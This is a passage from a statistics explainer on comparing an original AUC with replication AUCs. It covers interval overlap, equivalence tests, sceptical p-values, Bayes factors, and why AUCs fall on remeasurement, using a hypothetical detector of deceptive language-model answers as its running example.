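Overlap is far less informative. It happens about 99% of the time if the AUC held up and about 81% of the time if it fell to 0.65. A reader who started out thinking the two outcomes equally likely should, after seeing overlap, raise the probability that the AUC held up from 50% to only about 55%, which is hardly enough to say the AUC has replicated.

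The other argument for the rule is convenience. Schenker and Gentleman agree that it is simple and handy when an article lists or graphs intervals, but they advise against it for formal testing unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better method. Readers of AUC studies usually have that information, because they can divide the width of a plain 95% interval by 3.92 to get the standard error. The difference test then takes one more line of arithmetic.

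Plotting the intervals is still useful because it shows both AUCs and how precise each one is, which a p-value alone does not. Cumming's half-arm rule is almost as quick as checking for overlap and corrects the worst of its error. Both checks assume independent studies, so neither applies to two systems scored on the same cases.

### Shorter intervals

One repair keeps the visual rule but shortens the intervals until touching corresponds to p = 0.05. Each arm must then be

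1.96 × √(s₁² + s₂²) / (s₁ + s₂)

standard errors long. With equal standard errors the multiplier is 1.96/√2, or 1.386, and an interval of that length has a confidence level of 83.4%. This is where the common advice to plot 83% or 84% intervals comes from.

The multiplier is about 1.41 for comparing the original with either Replication A or Replication B. The shortened intervals for the original and Replication B run from 0.76 to 0.94 and from 0.42 to 0.68, so they are now well apart. Those for the original and Replication A still overlap slightly, between 0.76 and 0.77. Both results now match those of the difference test.

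The advice works fairly well when intervals are lopsided. MacGregor-Fors and Payton simulated 48 skewed distributions and found that a level of about 84% nearly always came closest to a 5% test. But they compared samples from the same population, and the right level changes when one estimate is more precise than the other or when the estimates are correlated. Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, reanalysed a political science experiment with 30 comparisons of interest. Checking whether the 95% intervals overlapped gave the wrong answer for seven of them. The 84% intervals gave the right answer for all 30, but their theoretical error rates ranged from 4.7% to 7.9% across comparisons. Armstrong and Poirier suggest running the proper tests first, then searching for a confidence level at which the overlaps match the test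 results.

That is sensible for a graph with many estimates, but it helps little when comparing one original with one replication. Corotto (2020), in *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality*, promotes intervals of this kind but concedes that they are "not too important" with only two samples, since there is no larger pattern to assess. Cumming objects that readers are used to 95% intervals, and most will mistake an 83% interval for one, which makes each estimate look more precise than it is.

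Even if the intervals are shortened so that checking for overlap exactly matches the difference test, overlap does not show that the AUCs agree, because a large p-value does not show that either. The last two columns of the pass-rate table also apply to shortened intervals. If the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, they would still overlap 54% of the time with 20 cases per class and 75% of the time with ten. Shortening the intervals lowers the pass rate for failed replications, but small studies still pass more easily. To show agreement, a study has to rule out differences large enough to matter, and a rule that is easier to pass with wider intervals cannot do that.

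### Rules that require one estimate to fall inside the other interval

Under a stricter rule, a result has replicated if the second study's AUC lies inside the first study's 95% interval. A variant of this rule instead requires the first study's AUC to lie inside the second study's 95% interval.

Even when two studies estimate the same true AUC, the second estimate should fall inside the first study's 95% confidence interval less than 95% of the time, because the interval doesn't account for the second estimate's sampling error. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the expectation of 95% among common misreadings of a confidence interval, along with the belief that overlapping intervals mean no significant difference.

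If both studies estimate the same AUC with standard error s, the gap between their estimates has a standard error of √2 × s. The second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval if the gap is below 1.96s, which is 1.96/√2 = 1.386 times the gap's standard error. Assuming normal sampling error, this happens 83.4% of the time, so about one true replication in six falls outside the interval through sampling error alone. Cumming's *Replication and p Intervals* gives the same 83% for exact replications of equal size. The figure matches the level of the shortened intervals because both calculations divide 1.96 by √2.

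The rate changes when the studies differ in size, and the direction depends on whose interval the rule uses. If the study that supplies the interval has standard error s₁ and the other has s₂, the chance of capture is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within

1.96 / √(1 + (s₂/s₁)²)

of zero. Suppose the replication has four times as many cases as the original, and so about half its standard error. The original's interval then captures the replication's estimate 92% of the time. The replication's own, narrower interval captures the original estimate only 62% of the time. As the replication grows without limit, the first rate approaches 95% and the second approaches zero, because a near-perfect replication has an interval too narrow to include any original that was even slightly off. The second version of the rule thus penalises teams for running large replications.

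Both replications of the deception detector fail both versions of the inclusion rule. Their AUCs, 0.65 and 0.55, are below the original's plain interval, which starts at 0.73, and neither replication's interval reaches the original AUC of 0.85. Inclusion rules are therefore much harder to pass than the overlap criterion. If the true AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, with 20 cases per class, the replication's AUC would land in the original's interval about 23% of the time, and the original's AUC would land in the replication's interval about 39% of the time.

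With small samples, the verdict can also depend on how the intervals were calculated. A third replication, again with 20 cases per class, might have an AUC of 0.70. Its plain interval, 0.54 to 0.86, would contain the original AUC of 0.85, but the original's plain interval does not contain 0.70. When the intervals are calculated on the logit scale, the original's, 0.68 to 0.94, does contain 0.70, but the replication's, 0.52 to 0.84, would narrowly exclude 0.85.

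The best-known use of an inclusion rule comes from psychology. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three journals, using the original materials where it could. Only 47% of the original effects lay inside the replication's 95% interval. Even if both studies estimate the same true effect, the expected rate is below 95%. It is about 83% when the studies are the same size and about 74% when the replication has twice as many participants. The observed 47% is well below both rates, and the project's other results also suggest poor replication. The replication effects were on average half the size of the originals, and 36% of the replications were statistically significant, compared with 97% of the original studies.

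The interval result was disputed in *Science* in 2016. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued, based partly on another project in which dozens of laboratories repeated the same experiments, that sampling error and departures from the original procedures could explain many of the failures. They said the data were consistent with psychology being highly reproducible. Christopher Anderson and colleagues, writing for the original collaboration, replied that sampling error alone would give a 95% success rate only if the replications had infinitely large samples. They also objected that Gilbert's team had drawn causal conclusions from selected correlations, and concluded that the data did not yet justify either optimism or pessimism.

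The capture formula supports Anderson and colleagues on the statistical point, but the inclusion rule cannot show which side is right on the wider question. Original estimates fall outside the replication's interval more often than expected if the original results were inflated, if the replications measured something slightly different, or if both are true.

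## Which other criteria can judge whether two AUCs agree?

Statisticians have proposed many alternatives to comparing confidence intervals. Heyard and colleagues collected 50 metrics from 49 large replication projects and 95 methodological papers, and concluded that no metric is best in general because each is suited to a different question. For example, a detector can still perform better than chance after its AUC has dropped sharply. Two AUCs can also be statistically compatible even though neither study was large enough to show that they are close. A team therefore has to decide what it wants to know before it picks a criterion.

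Eight criteria are suitable for comparing the AUC from one original study with the AUC from one replication. In the formulas below, AUC₁ and s₁ are the AUC and standard error from the deception detector's original study (0.85 and 0.062). AUC₂ and s₂ are the AUC and standard error from the replication (0.65 and 0.087 for Replication A, 0.55 and 0.092 for Replication B).

### Does the detector still beat guessing?

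The most familiar criterion is statistical significance. A replication succeeds if both studies find an effect in the same direction with a p-value below a fixed level, usually 0.05. Of the 49 projects that Heyard and colleagues examined, 32 used some version of this rule.

For an AUC, the effect is the distance from 0.5, and the test statistic is

z = (AUC₂ − 0.5) / √((m + n + 1) / 12mn)

where m and n are the numbers of positive and negative cases. The denominator is the standard error for a detector whose scores carry no information, which is 0.092 with 20 cases per class. The original's AUC is 3.8 of these standard errors above 0.5, so its p-value is about 0.0002. Replication A has p ≈ 0.10 and Replication B has p ≈ 0.59, so both fail.

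With 20 cases per class, an AUC has to reach 0.68 to be significant. A detector with a true AUC of 0.65 would miss that threshold about 64% of the time, even though it beats guessing. With 200 cases per class, the threshold drops to 0.56. Because the significance criterion doesn't compare the two AUCs, a replication of that size with an AUC of 0.57 would count as a success even though the detector had lost most of its ability.

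A failed replication also provides little information when the original result was weak. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how often published findings would be significant again in a replication of the same size. For a finding with p = 0.05, the chance was between 10% and 25%, depending on the field. In experimental economics, a failed replication of such a finding raised the probability of a near-zero effect only from 16% to 21%, while a successful one lowered it to 2%. The deception detector's original p-value is much smaller than 0.05, so a replication should be more likely to succeed, but a failure may still be less informative than a success.

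Uri Simonsohn's "small telescopes" method (2015) tests whether the replication's effect is significantly smaller than the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If it is, the original study was too small to have reliably detected an effect of the size found in the replication, and the replication counts as a failure.

The original study of the deception detector needed an AUC of 0.68 for significance. A detector with a true AUC of about 0.64 would reach that about a third of the time, so 0.64 is the benchmark. Replication A is just above the benchmark and Replication B is about one standard error below it (one-sided p ≈ 0.16), so neither fails. With 20 cases per class, a replication fails only if its AUC is below about 0.50, so a useless detector would pass about half the time. With 50 per class, a useless detector would fail about 81% of the time. The method is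 therefore a poor choice unless the replication has a clearly larger sample than the original.

Another approach is to pool the two studies and test whether the combined AUC exceeds 0.5. The usual formula gives each study a weight equal to one over its squared standard error:

pooled AUC = (AUC₁/s₁² + AUC₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

The pooled AUC for the original and Replication A is 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.88. For the original and Replication B, it is 0.76, with an interval of 0.65 to 0.86. Both are far above 0.5, so both replications pass. But a replication with an AUC of exactly 0.5 would also pass, because the pooled AUC would still be 0.74.

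Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the Results of Replications in Software Engineering*, argue for pooling results. Experiments in their field have a median of 34 observations, so p-values and effect sizes vary widely even when every study estimates the same true effect. They say researchers should therefore treat the first result as one small piece of evidence rather than as a standard for later studies to reproduce. This is good advice for estimating an AUC from several sound studies. Held (2019), in *A New Standard for the Analysis and Design of Replication Studies*, objects that pooling takes the original result at face value, when the purpose of a replication is to test whether that result can be trusted.

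Pooling also favors high AUCs, because they have smaller standard errors. The original gets about twice the weight of either replication, although all three studies used 40 answers. Pooling on the logit scale instead gives the original too little weight, and produces 0.74 for the original and Replication A, and 0.68 for the original and Replication B. When studies are equally large, a simple average avoids both distortions, and here it gives 0.75 and 0.70.

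### Could both studies have the same true AUC?

The difference test already gave p ≈ 0.06 for Replication A and p ≈ 0.007 for Replication B. It also yields a 95% interval for the size of the difference:

(AUC₁ − AUC₂) ± 1.96√(s₁² + s₂²)

For Replication A, the interval around the observed difference of 0.20 runs from −0.01 to 0.41. For Replication B, the interval around 0.30 runs from 0.08 to 0.52.

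The interval for the difference between the AUCs is more useful than the p-value. For Replication A, it includes zero, which would mean no change in the detector's performance. It also includes a drop of 0.35, which would lower an AUC of 0.85 to 0.50, or chance. A reader who sees only "no significant difference" could easily miss how little the two studies have established.

A prediction interval starts from the original result and gives the range in which the replication's AUC should fall if the true AUC has not changed. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, worked out such intervals for means, correlations and standardised mean differences, using the original result and the sizes of both studies. The same reasoning gives an approximate interval for an AUC:

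AUC₁ ± 1.96√(s₁² + s₂²)

This interval allows for sampling error in both studies. Replication A's AUC of 0.65 is just inside its interval of 0.64 to 1.06, while Replication B's AUC of 0.55 is outside its interval of 0.63 to 1.07.

These verdicts match those of the difference test because the two methods are the same calculation when they use the same standard errors. The replication lies inside the prediction interval, and the difference is non-significant, if AUC₁ and AUC₂ differ by less than 1.96√(s₁² + s₂²).

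In practice, they may not, because a team that computes the interval before the replication does not know s₂ and has to assume a value. If it assumes the original's standard error of 0.062, the interval is 0.68 to 1.02, and Replication A falls outside. On the logit scale, the same assumption gives 0.59 to 0.96, and Replication A is inside again. The logit version is the better forecast for samples this small. Both versions assume that the studies differ only through sampling error, so an interval for a new setting should be wider to allow for real variation in the AUC.

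The main weakness of a prediction interval is that it becomes very wide when the original study is small. The interval of 0.59 to 0.96 includes the AUCs of both poor and excellent detectors, so a replication can easily fall inside it without confirming much.

### Are the two AUCs close enough?

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The difference test assumes that the AUCs are equal until the data show otherwise, while the equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least some margin until the data show that they do not. Samantha Anderson and Scott Maxwell proposed it for replications in 2016. Pawel, Consonni and Held (2023), in *Bayesian Approaches to Designing Replication Studies*, set out the calculation, in which a replication succeeds if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin on either side of zero. Researchers conventionally use a 90%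 interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level:

(AUC₁ − AUC₂) ± 1.645√(s₁² + s₂²)

With a margin of 0.10, the interval has to fit between −0.10 and 0.10 to establish equivalence. It runs from 0.02 to 0.38 for Replication A and from 0.12 to 0.48 for Replication B, so neither does.

A small sample does not make this test easier to pass, because a wide interval cannot fit inside a narrow margin. But failing the test does not show that the AUCs differ. Replication A would have failed even if it had matched the original AUC of 0.85 exactly, because the 90% interval for the difference would have run from −0.145 to 0.145.

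A larger replication could not have solved this problem. As the replication grows, s₂ shrinks towards zero, but s₁ stays at 0.062, so the interval always extends at least 1.645 × 0.062, or about 0.103, on either side of the difference. That is too wide to fit within a margin of 0.10 on either side of zero, so no replication, however large, can establish that its AUC is within 0.10 of the original's. The minimum of 0.103 is only just above the margin, but for a 95% interval it would be 0.122.

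The table gives the smallest margin that could work for an original AUC of 0.85, assuming the replication AUC is also exactly 0.85.

| Cases per class in the original | Smallest margin, replication of equal size | Smallest margin, unlimited replication |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| 20 | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| 50 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.032 |

These are best cases, because two observed AUCs will rarely be identical. Suppose a team accepts a margin of 0.15 and the detector's true AUC has not changed. With 20 cases per class in both studies, the chance of establishing equivalence is about 4%. A replication with unlimited cases would raise it to about 55%, and the remaining failures would all come from sampling error in the original study.

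An original study with a small sample is also hard to refute. Even if the replication had an unlimited sample, its AUC would have to differ from the original estimate by more than 0.122 for the difference to be significant, so a true AUC of 0.74 would still be compatible with an original estimate of 0.85. With a replication that large, the comparison is hardly worth making, because the replication has measured the AUC almost perfectly and readers can use its figure.

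### Would the replication persuade a sceptic?

Held's sceptical p-value tests whether the replication would convince someone who doubts the original result. The method first gives this sceptic a prior belief, a normal distribution centred on no effect and just narrow enough to make the original result unconvincing. It then tests whether the replication's result conflicts with that prior.

For the original AUC of 0.85 and a one-sided level of 2.5%, the sceptic needs a very narrow prior, with a standard deviation of 0.023. The sceptic is then 95% sure that the true AUC is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Under this prior, and allowing for sampling error, Replication A's AUC should fall within about 0.09 of 0.5 roughly two-thirds of the time. It was 0.15 away, which is surprising, but the one-sided tail probability of 0.049 is still above 2.5%.

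The sceptical p-value is the lowest level at which the replication would succeed. To calculate it, write t₁ and t₂ for the distances of the two AUCs from 0.5, each divided by its own standard error, and find the value of z that is smaller than both and satisfies

(t₁²/z² − 1)(t₂²/z² − 1) = s₁²/s₂²

The sceptical p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For Replication A, t₁ is 5.61, t₂ is 1.72 and the ratio on the right is 0.51. The solution is z = 1.68, which gives a sceptical p-value of 0.047. For Replication B, it is 0.29.

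Held's original rule compared the sceptical p-value with an ordinary significance level, but it was very strict. Held, Micheloud and Pawel (2020), in *The Assessment of Replication Success Based on Relative Effect Size*, recommend a one-sided level of 0.062 instead. At that level, if the original result was only just significant, a replication can succeed only by finding a larger effect than the original did. In their example, a psychology experiment, the effect fell from 0.40 in the original to 0.15 in the replication. The replication was significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.004, but it failed at the 0.062 level because its sceptical p-value, which takes the drop in effect size into account, was 0.11.

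Replication A passes with a sceptical p-value of 0.062, but it fails on the logit scale, where the value is 0.079. Held warns that a large sceptical p-value can result simply from too small a replication, even when the two effects are nearly equal. Passing does not show that the AUCs are close either, because the sceptic doubts only that the detector works at all.

The replication Bayes factor, which Josine Verhagen and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers introduced in 2014, compares two predictions of the replication's result. One assumes that the effect is zero, or here that the true AUC is 0.5. The other uses the range of true values that the original study makes plausible. If sampling errors are normal, the Bayes factor is the ratio of two densities at AUC₂:

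- under guessing, a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation s₂
- under the original result, a normal distribution with mean AUC₁ and standard deviation √(s₁² + s₂²)

Replication A's AUC of 0.65 is about 1.6 times as likely if the true AUC is 0.5 (guessing) as if it is 0.85 (the original result). This is almost no evidence either way, because 0.65 is close to the midpoint between the two. Replication B's AUC is about 40 times as likely under guessing, which is strong evidence against the original result.

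The Bayes factor compares only two predictions, guessing and the original study's result, and leaves out the AUCs between them. If the detector's true AUC is 0.70, both predictions are poor, and the Bayes factor only shows which one is less poor. A result of 40 to 1 for guessing therefore means that guessing predicts Replication B much better than the original study does, not that the detector is useless.

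### How much the choice of criterion matters

The two replications receive the following verdicts.

| Criterion | Question | Replication A | Replication B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | Is the new AUC above 0.5? | Fails, p ≈ 0.10 | Fails, p ≈ 0.59 |
| Small telescopes | Is the new AUC too low for the original study to have detected? | Passes | Passes |
| Pooled estimate | Is the combined AUC above 0.5? | Passes, 0.78 | Passes, 0.76 |
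| Difference test | Do the AUCs differ by more than sampling error explains? | No significant difference, p ≈ 0.06 | Significant difference, p ≈ 0.007 |
| Prediction interval | Is the new AUC within the expected range? | Just inside | Outside |
| Equivalence within 0.10 | Are the AUCs close? | Not established | Not established |
| Sceptical p-value, level 0.062 | Would the replication persuade a sceptic? | Passes, 0.047 (fails on the logit scale) | Fails, 0.29 |
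| Replication Bayes factor | Does guessing or the original result predict the new AUC better? | Inconclusive, 1.6 to 1 for guessing | Guessing, 40 to 1 |

Replication A is inconclusive, because a detector that had kept its AUC of 0.85 and one that had fallen close to 0.5 could both have produced its result. An author who wanted to call it a success could still cite any of five criteria, and one who wanted to call it a failure could cite its lack of significance. Replication B is much clearer, but it also meets two of the criteria.

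Success rates in real projects also vary with the criterion. In the Open Science Collaboration's psychology project, 36% of replications were significant, with a 95% interval of 27% to 46% according to *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*. When the collaboration pooled each replication with its original, the share of significant results rose to 68%. Prasad Patil, Roger Peng and Jeffrey Leek found in 2016 that 77% of the replication effects lay inside a 95% prediction interval based on the original. Held found success at the two-sided 5% level for 11 of the 73 pairs that he could analyse, or 15%.

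The gap between 77% and 36% arises because roughly two in five replications must have been compatible with both the original effect and no effect. These studies count as failures under a significance test and as successes under a prediction interval, but they were actually inconclusive.

In *How best to quantify replication success?*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2021) compared seven criteria on simulated studies, where the true effects were known. They drew 20,000 effects close to zero and 20,000 real effects averaging half a standard deviation. Each original study had 25 to 100 participants, and each replication had twice as many. They varied publication bias from none, with every original study published, to complete, with only significant ones published. The table gives their results for five of the criteria at these two extremes.

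| Criterion | Near-zero effects that passed: every original published | Near-zero effects that passed: only significant originals published | Real effects that passed (range across all levels of bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance, p < 0.05 | 2.8% | 6.2% | 95% to 98% |
| Small telescopes | 24% | 52% | 99% to 100% |
| Pooled estimate, p < 0.05 | 5.9% | 41% | 98% to 100% |
| Bayesian pooled estimate | 3.7% | 29% | 97% to 100% |
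| Sceptical p-value, level 0.025 | 0.3% | 4.7% | 89% to 98% |

Muradchanian and colleagues found that no criterion performed best in every condition. Bayesian methods were slightly ahead overall. Pooling did well unless only significant original studies were published, in which case the sceptical p-value was among the best because it does not assume that the original result is accurate. The small telescopes method was clearly too lenient. Differences among the other methods were mostly small when compared across a wide range of thresholds.

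The simulation tested how well each criterion separates real effects from negligible ones. It excluded prediction intervals because they do not address whether an effect exists. For a detector, the corresponding question is whether it beats guessing, but a user usually needs to know more. A drop in AUC from 0.85 to 0.65 would count as a successful replication by the simulation's standard, although it could make the detector worthless in practice.

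### Agrees, disagrees or cannot tell

Most of these criteria classify every result as a success or a failure, but with a few dozen cases, many results are neither. Heyard and colleagues describe an alternative, the correspondence test of Steiner and colleagues, which combines a difference test with an equivalence test. If only the equivalence test is significant, the results are equivalent, and if only the difference test is, they differ. If both are significant, the difference is real but trivial. If neither is, the result is indeterminate. By this test, the comparison with Replication A is indeterminate, and Replication B differs from the original.

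A simpler version needs only the 90% interval for the difference and a margin fixed in advance. The AUCs agree if the whole interval lies within the margin and disagree if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the margin, the verdict is "cannot tell". With a margin of 0.10, Replication A's interval of 0.02 to 0.38 gives "cannot tell", and Replication B's interval of 0.12 to 0.48 gives "disagrees". The verdict for Replication B is close, since a 95% interval would start at 0.08, inside the margin.

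This rule treats small samples properly because its verdict for them is usually "cannot tell". With 20 cases per class in both studies and a margin of 0.10, the verdict can never be "agrees". If the detector's true AUC has fallen from 0.85 to 0.65, the verdict is "disagrees" about 24% of the time and "cannot tell" the rest of the time. With 200 cases per class, the verdict is "agrees" about 95% of the time if the detector is unchanged, and "disagrees" about 91% of the time if its true AUC has fallen to 0.65.

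A team that cannot delay a deployment decision can still use "cannot tell" as a third outcome, for example by keeping human review in place until a larger study is finished. If the team wrongly concludes that the AUC has replicated, it loses its reason to run that study.

The verdict depends on the margin, which should be chosen to suit the decision that the AUC will inform. In their psychology example, Pawel and colleagues use a conventional margin, a standardised difference of 0.2 between two groups. Such conventions suit AUCs poorly because the same change in standardised difference moves a high AUC less than one near 0.50. If scores in both classes are normal with equal spreads, a change of 0.2 moves an AUC from 0.50 to 0.56, but from 0.85 only to about 0.81. The fixed margin of 0.10 used here is no less arbitrary and is only an illustration.

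A better method is to set the margin by working out how many more deceptive answers the detector would miss at a lower AUC. Suppose a team can tolerate false alarms on 10% of honest answers. Under the same normal model, a detector with an AUC of 0.85 would then catch about 57% of deceptive answers, compared with 37% at an AUC of 0.75 and 23% at 0.65. If the team's safety plan requires the detector to catch at least half, the AUC must be about 0.82 or higher. That allows a margin of 0.03 below 0.85, and even an original study with 200 cases per class would be too small for an equivalence test that strict. If the detector only chooses which answers a human reads first, the team might accept an AUC of 0.70, which allows a margin of 0.15.

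This reasoning gives a minimum acceptable AUC. A team can test a replication against that minimum without using the original, so the replication can settle a practical decision even when it is unclear whether the two AUCs agree. Replication A's 90% interval, 0.51 to 0.79, rules out the required 0.82 but leaves open whether the AUC is at least 0.70. Replication B's interval, 0.40 to 0.70, also rules out 0.82 and only just reaches 0.70.

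If the original result was sound, setting it aside discards useful evidence. The simple average of the original and Replication A is 0.75, with a 90% interval of 0.66 to 0.84, which no longer rules out 0.82. Whether to include the original therefore depends on how far the team trusts it and on whether both studies measured the same true AUC.

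## Why do AUCs change, and usually fall, when they are measured again?

The comparisons so far assumed that the original study and its replications estimate the same true AUC and differ only by sampling error. Sampling error is about as likely to raise a second AUC as to lower it, but in practice second AUCs are mostly lower. Siontis and colleagues (2015), in *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent*, followed up 127 new models for predicting medical risk and found external validations for only 32. The median change in AUC was −0.05. The AUC fell by at least 0.03 for 19 models and rose by that much for none. If rises and falls of that size were equally likely, this result would be about as improbable as 19 heads in a row. The drop was nearly the same whether the validation team shared members with the original team (−0.04) or not (−0.05).

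An AUC may fall when it is measured again because the original team reported the highest of several AUCs, or because it used some of the same cases to build the system and to test it. The second study may also have tested the system on a different kind of case. Bad luck in the second sample cannot explain why AUCs fall more often than they rise.

### The best of several attempts

Suppose a team builds ten deception detectors, each reading a different layer of a language model, and all ten have a true AUC of 0.70. The team tests each on 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers and reports the best result. Each observed AUC has a standard error of 0.083. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best observed AUC should be about 0.70 + 1.54 × 0.083, or 0.83. AUCs from small samples have a shorter upper tail, which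 lowers this to about 0.82.

Replications of the winning detector will have an average AUC of 0.70, a fall of 0.12, even though the detector, the source of the answers and the analysis are unchanged. About one time in four, at least one of the ten detectors would reach 0.85, the AUC of the original study in the running example.

The table gives the average AUC of the best-scoring system when every system has a true AUC of 0.70 and their errors are independent.

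| Systems tried | 20 cases per class | 50 cases per class | 200 cases per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

Sample size affects this inflation more than the number of systems tried. Picking the best of 100 systems tested on 200 cases per class inflates the AUC less than picking the best of three tested on 20 per class.

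A team usually tests all its candidate detectors on the same answers, so their errors are correlated and the best score is inflated less than it would be if the errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two detectors, the expected best score of ten falls from 0.82 to about 0.79. Detectors from neighbouring layers of one model may be more strongly correlated than that. If the candidates differ in quality, the one with the best score is probably one of the better ones, but its score will still be too high on average.

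Selection also invalidates the difference test. If a team picks the best of ten independent detectors and another team retests it with 20 cases per class, the test will show a significant drop roughly one time in five, even though the detector hasn't changed. If the 0.85 in the running example was the best of ten results from detectors that each had a true AUC of 0.70, Replication A's 0.65 would be unremarkable. Even Replication B's 0.55 would not differ significantly from 0.70 (p ≈ 0.07).

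Readers rarely know how many systems a team tried, but selection can be visible across a whole literature. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, used a text-extraction program to search more than 19 million PubMed abstracts and collected 306,888 AUC values, including confidence limits. When they plotted the AUC estimates in steps of 0.01, there were clear excesses over a smooth curve just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and shortfalls just below. Many authors start to call a model "good" or "excellent" at those values, and nothing about diseases or patients would make AUCs bunch there.

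The bumps remained when White and colleagues kept only the highest AUC from each abstract. A similar pattern appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which doesn't select papers for novelty or impact, so editors' preferences probably don't fully explain it. The team lists ways researchers can push up an AUC, such as fitting hundreds of models on different subsets of predictors, removing cases that are hard to fit, or choosing the most favourable random seed when splitting the data. Some researchers do these things because they think this is standard practice.

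The histogram is good evidence that selection is widespread, but weak evidence of how much it inflates a typical AUC. Nudging a result from 0.79 to 0.81 adds to the bump but would make little difference when the AUC is measured again. Picking 0.86 over 0.76 inflates the AUC much more, yet might not show up in the histogram.

If researchers or journals favour high AUCs, small studies should report higher values than large ones, because their estimates vary more and so include more high values to choose from. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in 36 validation studies of tools that estimate the risk of reoffending. In independent studies with more than 500 participants, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Smaller studies and studies co-written by a tool's developers typically reported higher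 values. The clearest case was Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, whose highest AUC came from a small study involving its developers.

Selection is not the only possible reason, since small studies may also recruit and assess people differently. Fazel and colleagues ran a standard test for publication bias, which checks whether estimates vary with their standard errors, and found no clear evidence of it (p = 0.47). But the test suits AUCs poorly because high AUCs have smaller standard errors, which can hide selection among small studies.

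The same feature can make a test falsely indicate publication bias. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a review of models that predict whether facial nerve pain will return after surgery, treats a highly significant test result as confirmation of publication bias. However, the test statistic is negative (−9.6), which normally means that the less precise AUCs were lower, whereas suppressing poor results from small studies would make them higher. The Hanley–McNeil formula would produce a negative value even without any selection.

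### Testing on data that helped to build the system

A system's AUC is also too high if it is measured on the cases used to build the system. The excess is called optimism. The fitting procedure uses any pattern that separates the positives from the negatives in those cases, including chance patterns that do not recur in new cases. This is called overfitting, and it gets worse as the number of adjustable features grows relative to the number of cases.

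Suppose a team measures several features unrelated to deception in 20 deceptive answers and 20 honest ones, then fits the linear combination that best separates the two groups. On those 40 answers, the AUC would be about 0.7 with five features, about 0.8 with ten, and about 0.9 with 20. On new answers, it would average 0.5 in all three cases.

Choosing a threshold has a similar effect on sensitivity and specificity (the share of negatives correctly left unflagged), but it doesn't change the AUC of a fixed score. *Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis* (2019) measured this effect by simulation. In one setting with samples of 50, sensitivity and specificity both appeared to be 87% when each threshold was evaluated on the sample used to choose it. Their true averages were 84% and 82%.

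The usual remedy is to hold some cases back for testing. With few cases, researchers prefer cross-validation. Five-fold cross-validation divides the cases into five parts, trains on four, scores the fifth, and rotates until every case has a score from a system that was not trained on it. In the simulation, this brought the averages back to 84% and 81%.

Cross-validation removes most of the optimism on average, but it adds no new cases, so a cross-validated AUC from 40 answers still has at least roughly the sampling error of any other AUC from 40 answers. It also depends on the random split, so a team that repeats the split can pick the highest AUC.

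Pigoni, Delvecchio and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning and the prediction of suicide in psychiatric populations*, reviewed 81 studies and named the lack of external validation samples among the field's main limitations. One of these studies used 12 measurements of brain chemistry to classify patients with bipolar disorder by whether they had suicidal thoughts. It reported a cross-validated AUC of 0.90 from 32 patients with such thoughts and 18 without. The logit interval for that AUC is 0.78 to 0.96, even if the cross-validation was flawless and nobody tried another set of measurements.

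Cross-validation fails when information about the held-out cases leaks into training. This often happens when a team chooses features using the full dataset and cross-validates only the final fitting step. If a team screens 100 useless features on 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers, the best one will have an AUC of about 0.73. A detector built on that feature will have nearly the same AUC in cross-validation, because the team used every held-out answer to choose the feature. The remedy is to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of features, inside each round of training.

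Leakage can also come from the features. White and colleagues give the example of predicting a diagnosis from blood tests taken after it. No split of the data will expose this, because the training and test cases both contain the information that gives away the diagnosis.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a hip-fracture detector that researchers trained on X-ray images from several sites. It had an AUC of 0.78 on test images drawn at random from the same collection. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the researchers matched the fracture and non-fracture cases on age, sex and other patient characteristics, and to 0.52 when they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Most of the detector's apparent skill therefore came from patient and hospital characteristics that were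 associated with fractures in those hospitals. The AUC of 0.78 may have been accurate for that collection, but a hospital that uses one scanner for everyone should expect a much lower one.

### Easier and harder cases

An AUC can also change even when selection and optimism did not affect the original figure, because the AUC averages over pairs of cases, and some pairs are easier to rank than others.

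Suppose the deception detector scores a blatant lie above an honest answer 95% of the time, and a subtle lie above an honest answer 65% of the time. The AUC is then 0.85 if two-thirds of the lies are blatant and the rest are subtle (⅔ × 0.95 + ⅓ × 0.65), and 0.65 if all of them are subtle. These are the AUCs of the original study and Replication A, so a change in the mix of lies could explain the whole gap without any sampling error. The mix of honest answers matters just as much, because an honest answer that hedges and corrects itself may be harder to tell from a lie than a plain statement of fact.

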